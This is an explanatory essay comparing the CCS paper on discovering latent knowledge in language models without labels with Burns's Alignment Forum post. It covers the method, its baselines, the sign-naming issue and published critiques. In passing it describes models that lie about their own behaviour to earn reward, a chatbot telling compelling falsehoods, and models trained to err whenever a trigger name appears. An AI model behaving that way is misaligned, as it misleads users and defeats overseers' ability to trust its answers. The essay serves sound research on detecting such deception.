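# Two presentations of contrast-consistent search: the ICLR 2023 paper and the Alignment Forum post

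## What was published, where, and for which readers?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for judging whether a statement is true or false from the numbers inside a language model, without using the model's answers or answers supplied by people. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. Its authors were Collin Burns, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, and Haotian Ye of Peking University. They put the paper online in December 2022, and it appeared at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference.

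Eight days after the paper went online, Burns, writing alone, published a second text about the same work, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge …” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022). It appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for people who study AI alignment, which is roughly the problem of getting very capable AI systems to act as people intend. Burns wrote it for that audience and mostly about concepts, whereas the paper is mostly about experiments. From here on, "the paper" means the conference paper and "the post" means Burns's forum text.

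The alignment motive appears in the ICLR paper as well as in the Alignment Forum post. Burns and colleagues listed "AI alignment", "honesty", "truthfulness" and "AI safety" as the paper's first keywords, ahead of "large language models" and "interpretability". The abstract opens with how training can leave a model "misaligned with the truth", and the conclusion discusses models that learn to lie about their own behaviour because lying earns a higher reward. The paper and the post differ in emphasis and in caveats.

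### Activations and linear probes

A typical language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It does this through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, for every token in the text and passes the lists to the next layer. Training adjusts the model until it predicts well, and the activations come to encode whatever helps it do so, without anyone assigning them meanings. Burns and colleagues mostly use one list per text, the one for the last token at the last layer.

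A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes such a list as its input. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. If φ(x) is the list of activations for a text x, θ the list of weights and b the constant, the probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a model had only three activations, with the values 0.2, −1.0 and 0.5 on some sentence, and the probe's weights were 1, −2 and 0, with no constant. The weighted sum is 2.2 and σ(2.2) is about 0.90, so the probe gives the sentence a probability of about 90% of being true. Real models have hundreds or thousands of activations per token, but the arithmetic is the same. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a "truth direction", and the probe measures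 how far a text's activations lie along it.

Researchers usually fit a probe's weights to separate sentences that people have labeled true from sentences they have labeled false. CCS fits the same kind of probe without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

Researchers like linear probes partly because they are weak. A large network attached to the activations might work out the answers itself, but a weighted sum can hardly do that. If a weighted sum separates true sentences from false ones, the model has probably already done most of the computation needed to tell them apart. This does not show that the model uses the information when it produces its output, or that the probe has found truth rather than something that correlates with truth in the test sentences.

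### Why a model can output what its activations contradict

Burns and colleagues start from the problem that training can reward models for saying false things. A model trained to imitate human text also learns common misconceptions, because predicting what people write includes predicting their mistakes. A chatbot trained to keep users engaged may do best by telling compelling falsehoods. If people instead reward the answers that look right to them, they reward errors they cannot detect as much as correct answers. They argue that making models bigger probably won't fix this, because the fault lies in the training objective rather than the model's abilities, and a model that imitates people better also reproduces their mistakes better.

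Burns and colleagues hypothesize that a model's activations represent truth because truth is a useful feature for many tasks. For example, a model predicting the transcript of a quiz would do better if it computed the right answer to each question and estimated how good the contestant is. With a poor contestant, the best prediction is a wrong answer, so the model may output one even though it used the right answer in its computation. The hypothesis is about what training tends to produce, and it doesn't guarantee that a given model computes whether a given sentence is true.

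*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, a later study from the research group EleutherAI, describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and only then. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually still recovered the correct answer. The training more or less created this gap between output and activations, so the study illustrates the gap better than it shows how common it is in ordinary models.

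### Eliciting latent knowledge

Alignment researchers already called the general problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed it with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those plans protect the diamond, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. To predict that footage correctly, the system must in some sense "know" about the tampering, so the problem is how to train it to report the tampering when asked. Training it on cases that people can check is not enough, because a "direct translator", which translates its own knowledge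 into human terms, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the footage would believe, give identical answers in all of those cases. Their answers differ only where people cannot check. Christiano and colleagues also apply a worst-case standard, rejecting a training strategy if it would produce the human simulator in even one coherent scenario, however unlikely. They fear that methods which work on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. In January 2022, Christiano (2022) reported in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that ARC could still describe such a failure for every strategy it had thought of.

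Burns and colleagues cite ELK as closely related to their problem, but they don't require a solution to work in the worst case. They treat recovering a model's knowledge as an empirical problem on which current models allow progress. High accuracy on question-answering datasets therefore counts as a step forward in the paper, while no level of accuracy on them could amount to a solution by ARC's standard. Knowing this difference makes much of the later disagreement about CCS easier to follow.

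### The conference and the forum

ICLR covers the whole of machine learning, from computer vision to robotics, and most of its reviewers have no particular connection to alignment. Its 2023 *Call For Papers* set out double-blind reviewing, in which authors and reviewers do not see each other's names. Submissions go up on OpenReview, a website that hosts papers together with their reviews, which anyone can read. Reviewers give comments and scores. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview*, a compilation of conference statistics, has separate entries for overall rating, confidence, correctness, technical novelty and empirical novelty. After the reviews come out, authors can reply and upload a revised text. The reviewers then confer privately with an area chair, who oversees the paper's review, before a decision is made.

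ICLR limited the main text to nine pages, which matters when comparing the paper with the post. Appendices could be any length, but reviewers did not have to read them, so they might never have seen a caveat placed there.

ICLR 2023 accepted Burns and colleagues' submission as a poster ("poster accept"), the lowest and most common of three acceptance tiers. Paper Copilot counts 4,955 submissions and 1,575 acceptances, or about a third. Of the accepted papers, 1,204 were posters, 280 were labelled "top 25%" and 91 were labelled "top 5%".

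The Alignment Forum works differently. The team behind LessWrong, a broader discussion site, launched the forum in 2018 and runs both. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, between 50 and 100 members can post directly, without review. Other people's submissions wait up to three days for a decision, but they are already public on LessWrong, which also receives a copy of everything on the forum. Either way, no referee can demand changes before readers see the text. The forum mainly vets people, since membership is hard to get. It relies on comments and readers' votes to judge texts, a "distributed rating of quality" that the FAQ equates with peer review.

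LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an index of writing on the subject, lists Burns's post with 244 points and 41 comments. Another user had posted a bare link to the paper one day earlier, and that has 45 points and one comment.

Every winter, LessWrong users also review posts that are at least a year old. They vote on which ones deserve attention, write reviews, and then vote again. *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, the announcement of the round that covered Burns's post, suggested that reviewers ask whether a post makes accurate claims, and how they know. One person reviewed Burns's post. A LessWrong reviewer could draw on a year of other people's experiments, while the ICLR reviewers had to judge CCS within weeks of its submission, before other groups had had much chance to test it.

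### The order of events

The conference dates in the table are those ICLR set for all submissions. The reviewing and discussion periods come from ICLR's instructions to reviewers, and the dates of the post and ARC's report come from LessWrong's index.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 December 2021 | ARC publishes its report on ELK |
| 21 September 2022 | ICLR deadline for abstracts |
| 28 September 2022 | ICLR deadline for full papers |
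| 12–24 October 2022 | Reviewers write their reviews |
| 4 November 2022 | ICLR releases the reviews |
| 18 November 2022 | Discussion between authors and reviewers ends |
| 7 December 2022 | Burns and colleagues put the paper on the preprint server arXiv |
| 15 December 2022 | Burns publishes the post |
| 20 January 2023 | ICLR announces its decisions |
| 1–5 May 2023 | The conference takes place in Kigali, Rwanda |
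| 17 December 2023 – 14 January 2024 | LessWrong users review posts from 2022 |
| 2 March 2024 | Burns and colleagues put a revised version on arXiv |

(ICLR's official schedule gives 5 November and 21 January for the reviews and decisions, but in the small hours of Universal Time, when it was still the previous evening in the United States.)

The preprint and the post both came out after the discussion with reviewers ended and before ICLR's decision. ICLR allowed authors to put a paper on arXiv under their own names during anonymous review. If the conference kept to its schedule, Burns had been able to read the reviews for almost six weeks when the post went up, but did not yet know whether ICLR would accept the paper.

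The current arXiv version dates from March 2024, the last date in the table, which is ten months after the conference and more than a year after the post. It may contain sentences that were not in the paper when the ICLR reviewers read it or when Burns wrote the post.

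## How does the method separate true from false without labels?

CCS uses a set of yes–no questions and the activations of a trained language model to fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true. It does not change the model's weights. Instead of labels, it relies on the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Burns and colleagues expect that few other things a model represents follow this rule.

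### Contrast pairs

For every question, the researchers write two texts, called a contrast pair. One is the question followed by "Yes", and the other is the same question followed by "No". The model processes each text without choosing between them or generating anything, and the researchers save the resulting activations. The "Yes" text is true for "Are cats mammals?" and the "No" text is true for "Is 22+59=237?", but CCS doesn't use these labels. It uses only the fact that one text in each pair is true and the other is false.

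Any two mutually exclusive answers can replace "Yes" and "No". For the review "I loved this movie.", the question is whether the sentiment is positive or negative, and the two texts end in "positive" and "negative". For news articles, the prompt lists two topics, and the texts end in "choice 1" and "choice 2".

Burns and colleagues trained the probe without labels showing which answer was right, but they did use labels to prepare the questions. One news dataset has four topics, so they paired the right topic with a randomly chosen wrong one, which required knowing the right one. They also balanced the labels in each dataset.

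CCS uses the model's activations at the last token of each text. The proposed answer comes at the end, so by that token the model has processed the question and the answer together. Three of the six models in the paper have an encoder, which processes the input, and a separate decoder, which generates the output. When the researchers used the encoder's activations, they put the proposed answer in the encoder's input along with the question, because otherwise both texts in a pair would have produced identical activations.

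### Subtracting two separate averages

The two texts in a pair differ in whether they end in "Yes" or "No" and in whether they are true. CCS is meant to find the second difference, but the first is easier to find. A probe that detected only the word "Yes" would give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0. It would satisfy the rule about negation, but its probabilities would not indicate which answers are correct.

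Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts with their own average. Suppose a model has two activations. The first is 3 after "Yes" and −3 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. If "Yes" is right for half the questions, the average is (3, 0) for the "Yes" texts and (−3, 0) for the "No" texts.

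| Text | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", true | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "No", false | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| "Yes", false | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| "No", true | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |

After subtraction, the first activation is always 0, and the activations differ only according to whether the text is true. Subtracting a single average for all the texts would have changed nothing here, because that average is (0, 0).

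The subtraction removes only the average shift that "Yes" causes. If "Yes" shifts real activations differently after different questions, part of its effect remains, and the probe may detect that instead of truth. Burns and colleagues also rescale each set of activations, but describe this as less essential.

### The two losses

The probe has the form given earlier, p = σ(θ · φ + b), where φ now stands for the activations after subtraction. Write p⁺ for the probability it gives the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the probability it gives the "No" text. Training looks for the weights θ and the constant b that make the following two penalties, or losses, as small as possible when added together and averaged over all pairs:

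consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, so it is zero when the probe assigns one of the texts no chance of being true. Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence loss as a version of the law of excluded middle, the logical principle that every statement is either true or false.

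After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ both estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes". They may differ a little, so CCS takes their average, ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)], and compares it with 0.5.

For example, a probe might give the "Yes" text a probability of 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The 0.2 implies a probability of 0.8 for "Yes", which is 0.1 away from 0.9, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, 0.2² = 0.04. The total loss is 0.05, and the averaged probability of "Yes" is 0.85. The table compares this with other cases.

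| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The row with 0.5 twice shows why consistency isn't enough. A probe with all its weights at zero gives every text 0.5, which is perfectly consistent but useless, so the confidence loss penalizes it. Confidence alone isn't enough either, because a probe could classify every text as false, as in the row with two zeros.

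The confidence loss is slightly asymmetric, because it rewards a low probability for one text but not a high probability for the other. A probe that gave every text the same probability would get its lowest total loss, 0.2, at a probability of 0.4 rather than 0.5. Burns agreed in a forum comment that this loss "doesn't seem like quite what we want". Some later work uses a symmetric version, which takes the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

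Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the confidence loss does more than stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. When they removed it and prevented that answer in other ways, such as fixing the length of the weight vector so that the weights couldn't all shrink to zero, accuracy was still much lower than with the full method. Their explanation is that a probability near 0 or 1 requires a weighted sum far from zero, and with fixed-length weights the sum gets that large only along directions in which the activations vary a lot. The confidence loss therefore favors high-variance directions, and in contrast pairs the difference between true and false often lies along one of them.

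### Training the probe

Burns and colleagues start from random weights and adjust them over 1,000 passes through the data to reduce the total loss. They repeat this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, which they can identify without labels. Training is fast because there is only one weight per activation, plus the constant.

The random start can greatly affect accuracy. Schouten and Bloem trained probes from 30 random starts for each of nine datasets, using Llama-2-7b. On Amazon reviews, nearly every start gave 93% accuracy. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points when they used the answer token. Keeping the run with the lowest loss helps only to the extent that low loss goes with high accuracy.

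### Which side is "true"?

The last two rows of the table of losses show that a probe that is always right can have the same loss as one that is always wrong. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the true text and 0.1 to the false text in every pair. Reversing the sign of its weights and its constant produces a probe that gives 0.1 to every true text and 0.9 to every false one. Both probes have a loss of 0.01.

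When the two probabilities don't add up to exactly 1, a probe and its reversal can have slightly different losses. The pair (0.9, 0.2) has a loss of 0.05, and its reversal (0.1, 0.8) has a loss of 0.02. But this difference depends on whether the probabilities add up to more or less than 1, which has nothing to do with truth. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group has the answer "Yes".

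Burns and colleagues use the correct answers to decide which group is which. They try both ways of naming the groups on the test set, the 40% of each dataset held back from training, and report the higher accuracy. They mention this in one sentence of the method section, where they say they do it "for simplicity".

If a probe's raw accuracy is a, its reported accuracy is the larger of a and 1 − a. A probe that gets 30% of the questions right scores 70%, and no probe can score below 50%. Most of the test sets have 400 questions. At that size, answering by coin toss would score about 52% on average under this rule, instead of 50%.

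Untrained probes can do much better than 400 separate coin tosses. *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, a forum post on follow-up experiments, reports an average accuracy of 75% for probes with random weights on some easy datasets. If the activations already form two well-separated groups, many directions will split them fairly well, and the rule then labels the two sides true and false in whichever way is more accurate. So 50% is too low a baseline for judging a CCS score.

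The same post describes the choice of names as extracting "one bit of information" from the test labels. A supervised probe gets far more, since it is trained with the right answer to every question in the training set. When the groups are good, that bit would also be easy to get without the test labels. If the groups match the truth for 90% of questions, a person who checked a single random question would name them correctly nine times out of ten. But when a probe is close to chance, the rule raises its score even though its groups barely match the truth.

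Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, reviewed Burns's post for LessWrong's 2022 review and objected that the choice weakens the paper's repeated claims that CCS "uses no labels". Chan also thought the comparison with other methods was unfair, because their accuracy on the test set can fall below 50% and that of CCS can't. Chan did not consider this a major problem for the paper and, based on other people's experiments, expected the results to broadly hold under a fairer comparison.

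The objection seems right about the wording. Training the probe requires no labels, but reporting its accuracy as the paper does requires them twice, to name the groups and to count the correct answers. Any accuracy figure requires labels for counting. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) similarly describes CCS as unsupervised in training and supervised in evaluation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also uses labels to name the groups, but does so for every unsupervised method it tests, so that they all get the same advantage.

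### Naming the groups with "and"

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe how one could "in principle" work out which group is true without labels. Suppose CCS puts "Cats are mammals" in group A and "22+59=237" in group B. If the grouping is right, one of the statements is true and the other false, though we don't yet know which. Joining them with "and" therefore gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. If one runs "Cats are mammals and 22+59=237" through the model and the probe puts it in group B, then B is the group of false statements.

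Conjunction can be used to separate true from false without labels because it behaves differently if we swap true and false everywhere. The statement "x and y" is false when x and y have different truth values, but after the swap it would have to be true, which is how "or" behaves. Negation can't be used this way because it works the same after the swap.

The remedy requires a model that represents the truth of compound statements and a probe that still works on them. The conjunctions built this way are all false, so averaging them separately and subtracting the result would also remove the falsity they share.

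Burns and colleagues did not use the remedy in their experiments. In the forum comment on the confidence loss, Burns also discussed adding "and" and "or" to the training constraints. He worried that the open models of the time might handle such compounds too poorly for a linear probe to classify them accurately, but he still thought "someone should definitely try this".

Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) tried this remedy in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They report using "conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised", which suggests that the remedy can work in practice, but their abstract gives no figure for how often it names the groups correctly.

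### The simpler rival: clustering the differences

The paper also describes a simpler method, contrastive representation clustering (CRC). It uses the same pairs and subtracts the averages in the same way. It then subtracts the activations of each "No" text from those of the matching "Yes" text and looks for two clusters among the differences.

In the example with two activations, the difference is (0, 1) − (0, −1) = (0, 2) when "Yes" is right and (0, −2) when "No" is right. Everything the two texts share, such as the subject of the question, cancels out, so the difference should mostly reflect which text is true.

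Burns and colleagues find the clusters in two ways. The simpler one, which the paper abbreviates as CRC-TPC, uses the top principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. It sorts the questions into two groups by whether their differences are positive or negative along that direction. In the example, this is the direction of the second activation. The method computes the direction with standard linear algebra, so it needs no random starts or probabilities.

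Its weakness is that variance depends on scale. A network could store a feature at ten times the size and shrink it again in the next layer without changing its output, but that feature might then become the top principal component. The other version, bimodal salience search (CRC-BSS), avoids this by looking for a direction along which the differences form two tight clumps. It adds the variance among the negative values to the variance among the positive values, divides by the variance of all the values, and searches for the direction with the lowest ratio. If four questions have the values −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 along some direction, the ratio is about 0.005. If the values are evenly spread, at −3, −1, 1 and 3, it is 0.4. Multiplying all the values by ten would not change either ratio.

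Like CCS, both versions do not determine which group is "true", and their average accuracy is within about one percentage point of that of CCS. The methods are also related mathematically. For a probe without a constant, perfect consistency means that the weighted sums for the two texts in a pair add up to zero. CCS looks for a direction with this property, while its confidence loss favors a large spread. CRC-TPC considers only the spread of the differences. Schouten and Bloem combine these ideas by looking for directions in which what the texts share is small relative to the overall variation. They can calculate these directions exactly, without random starts, and found that the resulting probes performed about as well as CCS.

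### From clustering to CCS

Clustering came first in the project's history. Under the post, a reader asked how many major tweaks the method had needed before it worked. Collin Burns, posting as Collin, replied that he had thought about the problem for a while and become convinced that something of the kind should be possible, but the early experiments showed "no signs of life". Several details had to be right before any real signal appeared. Eventually a method based on principal components worked some of the time, and efforts to make it more reliable led to CRC-TPC.

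Burns and his colleagues then noticed that a good direction was often one of the top two principal components, but not always the top one. Burns also found it odd to care so much about variance when a network can rescale its activations freely. These observations led to CRC-BSS, which was somewhat more reliable. Burns gradually came to think that geometric methods such as clustering were decent but not the right way to look at the problem. He began to interpret CRC as a search for a direction that satisfies consistency properties, and another round of experiments led to CCS.

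The paper presents these ideas in the opposite order. It derives CCS from the logic of negation and brings in clustering later, as evidence that truth is easy to find in a model's activations. The reply under the post shows that the consistency argument came from trying to understand a method that already worked. The first working version therefore succeeded without the consistency loss, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. In another forum comment, Burns described CCS as "an unsupervised clustering method" and said that he mostly cared about finding clusters with high accuracy.

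## What did the conference paper stress?

The conference paper's title refers to discovering latent knowledge, but Burns and colleagues set themselves a more ordinary task, answering yes–no questions correctly using only a model's activations. Their abstract presents CCS as a method for doing this. On average, CCS is 4 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, its accuracy depends about half as much on how the question is worded, and it stays accurate when the researchers try to make the model answer wrongly. An ICLR reviewer with no interest in alignment could judge these results in the usual way, by looking at the datasets, the baselines and the size of the improvement.

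The main baseline is zero-shot prompting, in which the researchers ask a question without worked examples and take the answer to which the model gives the higher probability. Burns and colleagues write in the caption of the main results table, the discussion of those results and the related work section that beating this baseline was not their goal, or not the main one. They wanted to show that a method can get answers out of the model's activations without labels, and coming close to zero-shot would have been enough for that. Even so, the first set of results has the heading "CCS outperforms zero-shot", and the 4-point lead is the first result in the abstract. A reader who skims the paper will probably take this lead for the main finding.

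An early reader objected in a forum post, *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, that the experiments never measure latent knowledge. They compare the answers from CCS with the correct answers, which match the model's knowledge only if the model knows everything it is asked. A probe that perfectly reported a model's beliefs would lose a point for each false belief it reported. The reader accepted that latent knowledge could not be measured directly, but worried that CCS might work on factual questions and fail on those that matter more for safety, such as what an AI system is planning to do.

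### Six models and ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six language models. GPT-J produces text one token at a time, as chatbots do. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder and a decoder, and the last two were also trained on question answering and similar tasks. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder and learned by filling in hidden words.

The ten datasets were standard ones in language research. IMDB and Amazon contain reviews to classify as positive or negative, and AG News and DBpedia contain texts to classify by topic. The task in RTE is to decide whether one text implies another, and in QNLI whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Story Cloze involves choosing the more plausible ending of a story, COPA a likely cause or effect, and PIQA the practical way to do something. BoolQ consists of yes–no questions. People can answer all of these, so the experiments don't test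 whether CCS can recover something that people don't know. Many of the answers are "true" only in a loose sense, as when one story ending is more plausible than another.

The researchers used 1,000 examples from each dataset, except for COPA, which has only 500. They phrased each question in several ways, using 8 to 13 templates per dataset and 9 on average. This matters because a language model's accuracy can change a lot with the phrasing of a question.

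Zero-shot accuracy also falls when a model favors one answer regardless of the question. If a model nearly always assigns "Yes" a higher probability than "No", it will get most questions whose correct answer is "No" wrong, even if "Yes" has a smaller lead on those questions. Burns and colleagues correct for this by requiring "Yes" to lead by a certain margin, which they choose so that the model gives each answer half the time. This is calibrated zero-shot, the paper's usual baseline. It doesn't use the answer to any particular question, but it benefits from the researchers having balanced the datasets so that each answer is right half the time.

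RoBERTa and DeBERTa can't easily answer questions without further training. The researchers therefore trained both on MNLI, a separate dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and used those judgments as the models' answers. They applied CCS to the same retrained models.

They fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe trained on the correct labels, as an upper bound. The table shows average accuracy in percent, and the last column shows the standard deviation across templates in percentage points. Both exclude T0.

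| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| CCS trained on all datasets at once | 60.1 | 77.1 | 62.1 | 72.7 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 71.5 | 3.7 |
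| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 | 2.4 |

Burns and colleagues leave T0 out of the mean because its training data covered nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. That seems fair, since T0's zero-shot score partly reflects training on the answers. But the abstract describes the 4-point lead as an average across six models, and it covers only five. Including T0 would shrink the lead to 1.2 points.

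The lead also depends heavily on one model. CCS beats calibrated zero-shot by 12.7 points on T5 and by 5.7 on GPT-J, but only by about 2 on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, and on RoBERTa it does 2.2 points worse. Without T5, the average lead over the other four models would be about 1.9 points. T5's own answers are right only 58.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. One could argue that such a weak baseline exaggerates the benefit of CCS, but this is also the kind of case the method is meant for, in which the activations contain much more than the answers show.

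In an appendix, the researchers calculate that the 4-point lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test sets contain 3,800 distinct questions, which gives a standard error of at most about 0.8 points, so the lead is roughly five standard errors. This calculation accounts for chance in which questions were drawn from these datasets, but not for whether the lead would hold for other models. The uncertainty about other models is larger, because only five were tested and their results were so uneven.

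There are two further reasons to treat the lead with caution. CCS benefits from the choice of names on the test set, and according to Lawrence Chan's review of Burns's post, a fairer comparison lowers the headline numbers significantly, though not enough to overturn the results. The early reader suggested in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* that zero-shot accuracy might rise if the prompt described the model as an advanced AI that answers factual questions correctly. The same reader pointed out that 71% is far from reliable. That level of accuracy is not much use for judging whether an AI system is dangerous.

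The drop in the spread between templates, from 6.1 points for calibrated zero-shot to 3.2 for CCS, is more consistent across models than CCS's lead in accuracy. CCS has the smaller spread on all five models included in the mean. This may be partly because the researchers normally train one probe on all of a dataset's templates together, while zero-shot prompting handles each template separately.

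### How much of the gap does CCS close?

The supervised probe suggests how much a linear probe could get out of the activations if it had labels. The share of the gap that CCS closes is its lead over zero-shot divided by the supervised probe's lead over zero-shot. Starting from calibrated zero-shot, this is

(71.2 − 67.2) / (83.7 − 67.2) = 4.0 / 16.5, or about 24%.

Starting from uncalibrated zero-shot, it is

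(71.2 − 62.8) / (83.7 − 62.8) = 8.4 / 20.9, or about 40%.

A commenter under Burns's post wrote that CCS closes "about half" of the gap. The commenter was apparently Paul Christiano, since Burns's reply refers to their "current thinking on ELK". Neither average comes to half, and the paper's usual baseline gives only about a quarter. Measured from calibrated zero-shot, CCS closes about half of the gap only for T5 (49%). For GPT-J, DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, it closes between 18% and 26%.

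The commenter added that if the supervised probe only reported the model's honest answers, covering half the gap would look like a negative result. But the probe probably also learns the task from the labels. In RTE, for example, the labels show how strong an inference must be to count as an implication. Some of the remaining gap may therefore not come from knowledge that CCS failed to find. The supervised probe also isn't always more accurate than the other methods. On T0, its accuracy is 90.5%, the same as calibrated zero-shot.

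The commenter also argued that the lead over zero-shot matters whatever the paper's goal was. A model that is about to output an answer will presumably represent something very similar to that answer in its activations, so the commenter wasn't surprised that CCS matched zero-shot and thought the main thing to look at was how far CCS exceeds it. Burns replied that he also expected such a representation to exist, but would have expected to need labels to find it. The two were judging different claims. Matching zero-shot is good evidence that unsupervised search works at all, but only the lead over zero-shot can show that CCS finds knowledge the model doesn't express, and the average lead is small.

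### The misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues tried to answer the second question more directly by making the model's outputs worse. Language models are trained to imitate text, so a model that has just processed a series of false answers may give another false answer even if it "knows" better. If CCS recovers what the model knows, the accuracy of CCS shouldn't fall when the outputs get worse.

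The researchers began every prompt with seven questions and absurd answers to them. According to this prefix, human life expectancy in the United States is 10 years, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Two of the questions, including one about the square root of a banana, have no right answer. The table shows accuracy before and after the researchers added the prefix.

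| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 → 65.4 | 71.2 → 71.2 |

The paper features the result for UnifiedQA. The prefix lowered the model's zero-shot accuracy by 9.5 points and raised CCS's accuracy by 1.7, which put CCS almost 13 points ahead. This is by far the largest effect in the table. The prefix changed the other models' zero-shot accuracy by about 3 points at most, and it made GPT-J and RoBERTa slightly more accurate. On DeBERTa, CCS lost more accuracy than zero-shot did.

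Burns and colleagues acknowledge in the main text that most models are robust to the prefix, but the heading is "CCS is robust to misleading prompts", and the abstract doesn't mention that the prompts substantially misled only one model. The early reader wrote in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* that either CCS avoids a rare problem, or nobody knows whether it is robust, because the test did not disturb five of the six models.

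Burns and colleagues report a more serious difficulty in a footnote: the models behaved in a qualitatively similar way when the prefix contained correct answers. The falsehoods may therefore not be what lowers UnifiedQA's accuracy. The prefix might lower it just by being unlike the text on which the model was trained. For this reason, the researchers call the interpretation of the prefix "ambiguous" in the appendix. The footnote was already in the December 2022 version, along with the same average accuracies for zero-shot and CCS.

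The appendix offers some evidence that UnifiedQA does imitate the prefix. For IMDB reviews, the researchers looked at the tokens the model rated most likely. Without the prefix, the top two were "positive" and "negative", the two possible answers. With it, the most likely tokens had little to do with sentiment, and many were numbers, as are several answers in the prefix. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that the prefix causes the model to output false text. But a number is an irrelevant answer after a film review, so this output looks more like confusion than deception. The appendix's results table labels the condition "confusion" in some rows.

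How well CCS resists the prefix also depends on which activations it uses. For UnifiedQA, the researchers normally use the encoder's. When they used the decoder's instead, the prefix lowered CCS's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as zero-shot's. Like CCS on the encoder, the supervised probe didn't lose accuracy with the prefix, going from 89.8% to 90.1%. So the prefix apparently disturbs the later parts of UnifiedQA and leaves the encoder mostly intact, which would help any reasonable probe on the encoder.

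The experiment supports the modest claim that a model's answers can get worse while its activations still contain the right answers, which CCS can find without labels. It is weak evidence about models that give false answers because the context or their training calls for them.

### Is it the same "truth" everywhere?

After these results, Burns and colleagues ask in what sense CCS finds truth. They concede that in practice it "just finds a direction in representation space that attains high accuracy", and they call the experiments that follow a preliminary investigation.

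To check whether the probe learns something peculiar to each dataset, the researchers trained a probe on each one and tested it on all the others. For most datasets, these probes were about as accurate as one trained on the dataset itself, even when the answer words differed, such as "positive" and "negative" in one dataset and "yes" and "no" in the other. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8%, slightly more than the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The difference is smaller than the standard error, so it doesn't show that transfer helps, but it does suggest that transfer reduces accuracy very little. The researchers speculate that easy tasks such as Amazon work well for training because true and false answers are especially far apart in the activations.

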